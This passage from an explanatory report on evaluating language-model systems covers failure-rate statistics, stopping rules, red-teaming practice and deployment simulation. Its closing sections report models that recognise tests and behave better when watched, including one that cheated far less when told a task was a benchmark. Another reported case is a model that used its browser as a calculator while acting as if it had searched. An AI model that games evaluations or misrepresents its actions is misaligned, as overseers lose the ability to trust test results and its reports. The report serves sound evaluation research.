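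A team should read the flagged outputs if it wants examples of failures, but to measure the failure rate it should, by the formula, use most of its reviews on the unflagged outputs, because there are far more of them. Even with the best split of 2,000 reviews, the standard error would be about 12 failures, more than the 10 that exist.

Suppose the team instead reads every flagged output and uses its other 992 reviews on unflagged ones. It has a 98% chance of finding neither of the missed failures. If it finds neither, it can conclude only that the judge missed fewer than about 300, by the rule of three. Lowering that limit to 10 would take about 30,000 reviews.

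A better way to measure recall is to run the judge on known failures, collected from earlier models or written by experts. About 60 are enough to measure a recall of 80% to within ten percentage points, if they resemble the failures nobody has found yet.

Reviewing unflagged outputs is still useful for finding large blind spots. If the judge overlooks a whole kind of failure that occurs in 2% of outputs, a random sample of 300 unflagged outputs will almost certainly include an example. If the judge gives graded scores, the team can sample more heavily just below the cutoff and reweight the results, as in active testing.

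A second judge can shorten the flagged list. If it were as accurate as the first and made independent mistakes, it would cut the 1,008 flags to about 16, 6 of them real failures. But two language models probably share many mistakes, so more false alarms would remain. The second judge also discards one or two real failures, so a team that needs to keep every real failure should use it to rank the flags instead of deleting them.

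### Where expert red-teamers add most

Human and automated red teams are hard to compare fairly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that human attackers range from experts to novices and that automated methods often make orders of magnitude more attempts, so neither an average success rate nor a success rate per attempt is a fair measure. The number of new kinds of failure found per dollar would be a better measure for allocating a budget.

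By that measure, experts should be most valuable where automation has nothing to build on. In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red-teaming practice, one participant said that human experts are needed for the "cold-start" in a new domain, where there are no data or templates. They would write the first problems and principles, and automated tools would learn from those. Böhme and Paul instead start with the method that takes less effort, but the two approaches can be combined. Experts can write a small set of starting examples, automation can vary them until it stops finding anything new, and the experts can then search the areas it hasn't covered.

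People also shape the results of automated red-teaming through the instructions they write. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) took instructions from five real human red-teaming exercises, run by organisations such as Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. They rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. The same attacking model then wrote 100 prompts from each version and used them against five open-weight models, for 22,500 attacks in total.

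Instructions that named either a broad harm or one very specific harm succeeded more often than those in between. Instructions with examples did better, and those that defined the harm did worse. The result about specificity is firmer because the researchers varied it deliberately. Length, examples and definitions differed only because the five original texts did, so other differences between those texts may explain their apparent effects. Success rates also don't measure how varied the failures were. Still, rewriting the instructions costs almost nothing compared with running more attacks, so a team should try several versions before buying more computing.

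### Cheap proofs for the code around a model

Formal proof used to take more effort than any other check. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Such work has historically taken experts years, but this took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

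Fuzz tests feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned 239 of these tests into proofs that the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes. The proofs assume a single-threaded program, a fixed amount of memory and a model of the processor and operating system, and they don't rule out other kinds of bug.

Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that language models suit this work because a small, trusted program checks every proof and rejects any faulty ones the model invents. The false alarms and missed failures that make automated judges troublesome hardly arise. But the statement being proved can still be wrong. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification and assumptions. They work for a company that sells formal verification,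 but the limits on Claude's proofs illustrate the same point.

For a developer, this makes it attractive to move requirements out of the model and into ordinary code. Neural-network verifiers can't prove that the bank's support assistant will never attempt an unauthorised transfer, because a model with billions of parameters is far too large for them. But the payment code is a small program, so the team may be able to prove that it can't carry out a transfer without the customer's confirmation, whatever the model outputs. If so, the team no longer needs thousands of conversations to test for that failure. It can use them to test for failures that the payment code can't prevent, such as the assistant misleading a customer into confirming the wrong transfer.

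## When may testing stop, and what does a clean result show?

Unlike a proof, a series of test conversations has no natural end point, so the bank's team needs a rule for stopping. The right rule depends on the question:

- Is the failure rate low enough?
- Are new kinds of failure still turning up?
- Is each region settled?

More tests of the bank's money requests might reveal no new kind of failure, even though the failure rate on those requests would still be far too high.

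### A limit on the failure rate

The rule of three covers only runs with no failures. A *Clopper-Pearson interval* extends the same reasoning to any number of failures. For a 95% interval after k failures in N independent tests, the upper limit is the failure rate at which the chance of k or fewer failures is 2.5%, and the lower limit is the rate at which the chance of k or more is 2.5%. For 2 failures in 3,000 tests, the interval runs from about 0.008% to 0.24%.

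A team that needs only an upper limit on the failure rate can put the whole 5% chance of error on that side. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, it then needs about 3,000 tests if none fail, 4,700 if one fails or 6,300 if two fail.

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses these intervals to certify language-model systems. Its main contribution is a programming language for specifying the prompt distribution exactly. One program builds a graph that links harmful questions with related meanings. Each test is a conversation that follows a random path through the graph. Because the program draws every path independently from the same distribution, the interval is valid for that distribution.

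One result shows, with 95% confidence, that Qwen-3 4B has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts. This figure applies only to the prompts the program generates.

### Stopping when the results look good

A Clopper-Pearson interval assumes that the team chose the number of tests in advance, but a team that sees one failure in 3,000 tests may run more and check again. Suppose the true failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, and the team stops as soon as it has no failures in 3,000 tests, one in 4,700, or two in 6,300, and so on. Each check alone has a 5% chance of wrongly passing the model. The chance of a wrong pass within the first five checks is about 12%, and if the team keeps testing indefinitely, the model will eventually pass.

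A *confidence sequence* fixes this. It gives an interval after every test, and with 95% probability all of these intervals contain the true rate. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that this guarantee is equivalent to having a valid interval whenever the tester stops, whatever results prompted the decision.

One simple construction appears in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing claims about models' internals. It divides the allowed error δ among all possible stopping points, giving test n a share of δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²). These shares add up to δ. The interval after n tests is the observed rate plus or minus

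√(ln(2/δₙ) / (2n)).

This is too wide for rare failures. With δ at 5%, 3,000 clean tests give an upper limit of 5.8%, compared with 0.1% from the rule of three. Much of the difference arises because the formula allows for failure rates near 50%, where results vary most.

A running score works better here. To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000:

1. Start with a score of 1.
2. Multiply the score by 1.0008 after each pass and divide it by 5 after each failure.
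3. Stop when the score reaches 20.

Each multiplier is the probability of a result at a failure rate of 1 in 5,000 divided by its probability at 1 in 1,000. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000 or higher, the score does not grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20.

| Failures so far | Tests needed if the number is fixed in advance | Tests needed if the team can stop at any time |
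|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 3,700 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 5,800 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 7,800 |

Being able to stop at any time therefore requires about a quarter more tests. That seems worthwhile, since few teams will ignore their results until the planned end.

With confidence sequences, a team can also use past results to choose what to check next. In *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026), an automated judge scores every output, and which outputs a person reviews depends partly on the results so far. The interval stays valid because every output has some minimum chance of review, but a lower minimum makes the interval wider.

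### Settling many regions

*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) applies sequential limits to a single prompt. Sampling stops when the upper limit on the failure rate falls below the acceptable rate, or when the lower limit rises above it. A team can apply the same rule to a region, marking it good, bad or undecided.

With many regions, some will pass by luck. If 30 regions all have failure rates exactly at the acceptable limit and each has a 5% chance of passing wrongly, the chance that at least one passes is 79%. To keep that chance below 5%, the team can allow each region only a 5%/30 (about 0.17%) chance of passing wrongly. A region with no failures then needs about 2.1 times as many tests to pass.

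A release need not wait for every region that remains open. In the bank example, the untried languages can add at most 0.01 percentage points to the overall failure rate, because they make up a small share of use. But that small share is a poor reason to stop testing if one failure in those languages could empty a customer's account.

### Are new kinds of failure still turning up?

Suppose a team tests 2,000 random conversations and sees 12 kinds of failure exactly once each. The estimated chance that the next conversation will reveal a new kind is 12/2,000, or 0.6%, so the team can expect to find one in about 170 more tests.

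*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the *Good-Turing estimator* to software testing. Ecologists use it to estimate how much of a habitat's wildlife a survey has missed. In testing, the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once, divided by the number of tests n, estimates the chance that the next test will reveal a new kind. If one kind has probability q per test, the chance of seeing it exactly once in n tests is n · q(1 − q)^(n−1). Dividing by n gives q(1 − q)^(n−1), the chance that n − 1 tests miss this kind and the next one reveals it. Adding this up over all kinds gives the chance that the next test will reveal a new one.

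A standard formula from ecology, also in Böhme's paper, estimates the number of unseen kinds as about f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ kinds have appeared once and f₂ twice. If 12 kinds have appeared once and six twice, the estimate is 144/12, or 12 unseen kinds. If these are equally common and share the 0.6%, each would occur about once in 2,000 conversations, and another 2,000 tests should find seven or eight of them.

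Böhme tried the method on a fuzzer called AFL while it tested an image-processing library. The "kinds" were mainly paths through the program's code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it was about 8 in 10 million. The fuzzer had found no crashes. Because any crash would count as a new kind, the same figure is an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input causes one. This estimate applies only to inputs that this fuzzer can generate.

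For a language model, the estimate also depends on how the team divides failures into kinds. Splitting one bug into several kinds increases the number of kinds seen only once, and so do isolated false alarms by the judge.

### Why adaptive search breaks the estimate

The Good-Turing estimator assumes that every test comes from the same distribution. The fuzzer AFL violates this assumption because it keeps inputs that reach new code and mutates them, so one discovery can open up a new area of the program. Ten minutes into Böhme's run, AFL had executed 70.5% of the program's statements. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%. Most of the other forecasts were within one percentage point, so the bias can be small for long periods and then suddenly large.

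A red team's search can also make the estimated chance of finding a new kind of failure too low. Suppose the team tries ten variations of every new failure, and at least one of them usually fails too. Almost no kind of failure will then have been seen exactly once, so the estimate will be close to zero, however many kinds remain. The confidence sequences described above can correct a failure rate for adaptive choices when the team knows each item's chance of selection, but they don't correct the count of kinds seen exactly once. The simplest solution is to take that count from a separate random sample.

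### Keeping a random sample apart from the search

Measuring how common failures are requires the same sample. Suppose a team has 10,000 tests and uses 9,000 for an adaptive search, which finds 600 failures. The other 1,000 are random conversations, and one fails. The failure rate in the search is 6.7%, while the estimate for real use, based on the random sample, is between about 0.003% and 0.56%. Pooling the results would give 6%, which is neither the search's failure rate nor a valid estimate of the rate in real use.

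Evidence from OpenAI suggests that random samples also predict changes between models better than prompts chosen because they made earlier models misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took random conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a chosen user message, and had a new model write the next reply. They compared this method with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts chosen in that way. For kinds of disallowed content whose rate in real use changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the random conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, while the Challenging Prompts did so in 7 of 13, about what chance would give.

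Predicting exact rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the method had no lower error overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did better for most of the failures whose rates changed substantially, which are the ones a developer most needs to predict.

The team should choose the sample size or stopping rule in advance, and draw the sample without regard to what the search has found. It should use the same judge before and after release, as Williams and colleagues did, so that a change of judge doesn't look like a change in the model. If the team patches the failures in the sample, it needs a fresh sample to measure the result.

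### When use changes

Every interval so far applies only to the distribution that supplied the tests. If the bank opens in a new country, the untried languages could rise from 0.01% of use to 5%. The overall failure rate could then rise by up to five percentage points, even though the model hasn't changed and the earlier results were correct. Separate results for each region let the team recalculate the overall rate with the new shares, but they don't cover requests that customers had never made before.

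The largest prediction error in Williams and colleagues' study concerned a model using its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. The error came mostly from differences between the test environment and the real product, rather than from changes in what people asked. Without those differences, the largest error for any failure would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues warn that this may not hold when a new model can do things its predecessors could not, since old conversations may never require those abilities.

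Outside evaluators usually can't get recent conversations. When Williams and colleagues tried their method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, its average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The method was still accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones.

### When a patch changes the model

Clean results from before a patch apply to a model that the developer no longer plans to release. Rerunning the prompts that failed is useful, and Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping them as regression tests, which check that old failures have not returned. But training can correct the model's responses to those prompts while similar prompts still fail, or it can cause failures elsewhere.

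Some patches generalise. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the observed failures into new tests. It reports that improvements on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. The poor predictions from Challenging Prompts suggest that developers shouldn't assume improvements on tests will carry over to real use.

Patching and retesting until a round comes back clean is another way of stopping when the results look good. Suppose the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, no patch has any effect, and the team runs 3,000 fresh tests after each one. Each round has a 5% chance of being clean by luck, so the chance of at least one clean round in 14 is 51%. To limit this risk, the team can halve the allowed chance of a lucky clean round with each round, starting at 2.5%. The first round then needs about 3,700 clean tests, and each later round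 needs about 700 more than the one before.

### When the model recognises the test

A larger sample can't correct for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Depending on the model, they rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors.

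Williams and colleagues found a larger difference with GPT-5.2. When asked, it labelled as tests 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of conventional tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. It relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

These figures measure what models can do when asked, but models also recognise some tests unprompted. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Anthropic found internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and in under 1% of real conversations.

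The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick, tentative experiment that added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%, while the share for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

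In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. This is weaker evidence, because an obvious hazard might make a model both more suspicious and more careful. Bharadwaj describes research by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute which found that newer open-weight models mention being tested more often, and that this makes them look safer than they are.

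Tests can also make a model look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models at OpenAI in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six made the right decision less often in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested had no significant effect, but telling it the test's correct purpose substantially raised its success rate, and telling it an incorrect purpose lowered it. A model that guesses the purpose wrongly may therefore fail a test even though it would make the right decision in a similar real situation.

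It is also hard to derive a correction for test recognition from Anthropic's own reports. Its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 reports "only modest behavioral effects" from test recognition so far. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that, for the later Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's reviewers linked internal signs of test recognition to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how those choices would have differed in real use.

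If a model recognises 98.9% of tests and, in the worst case, never fails when it does, only 33 of 3,000 clean tests show how it behaves when it believes the situation is real. Those 33 can rule out only failure rates above about 9%. The effect of test recognition is probably smaller for most current models, but more tests of the same kind would not reveal its size. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

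Starting tests from real conversations removes many of the cues, as the 5.1% figure for simulated conversations suggests. Agents are harder to test this way because their tools need realistic files and replies. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools in coding sessions by OpenAI's staff, then asked another model to pick the real session from each pair. When the imitator had no extra information, the other model mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitator also had the original session, a matching copy of the code, records of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. Few outside evaluators have access to such records.
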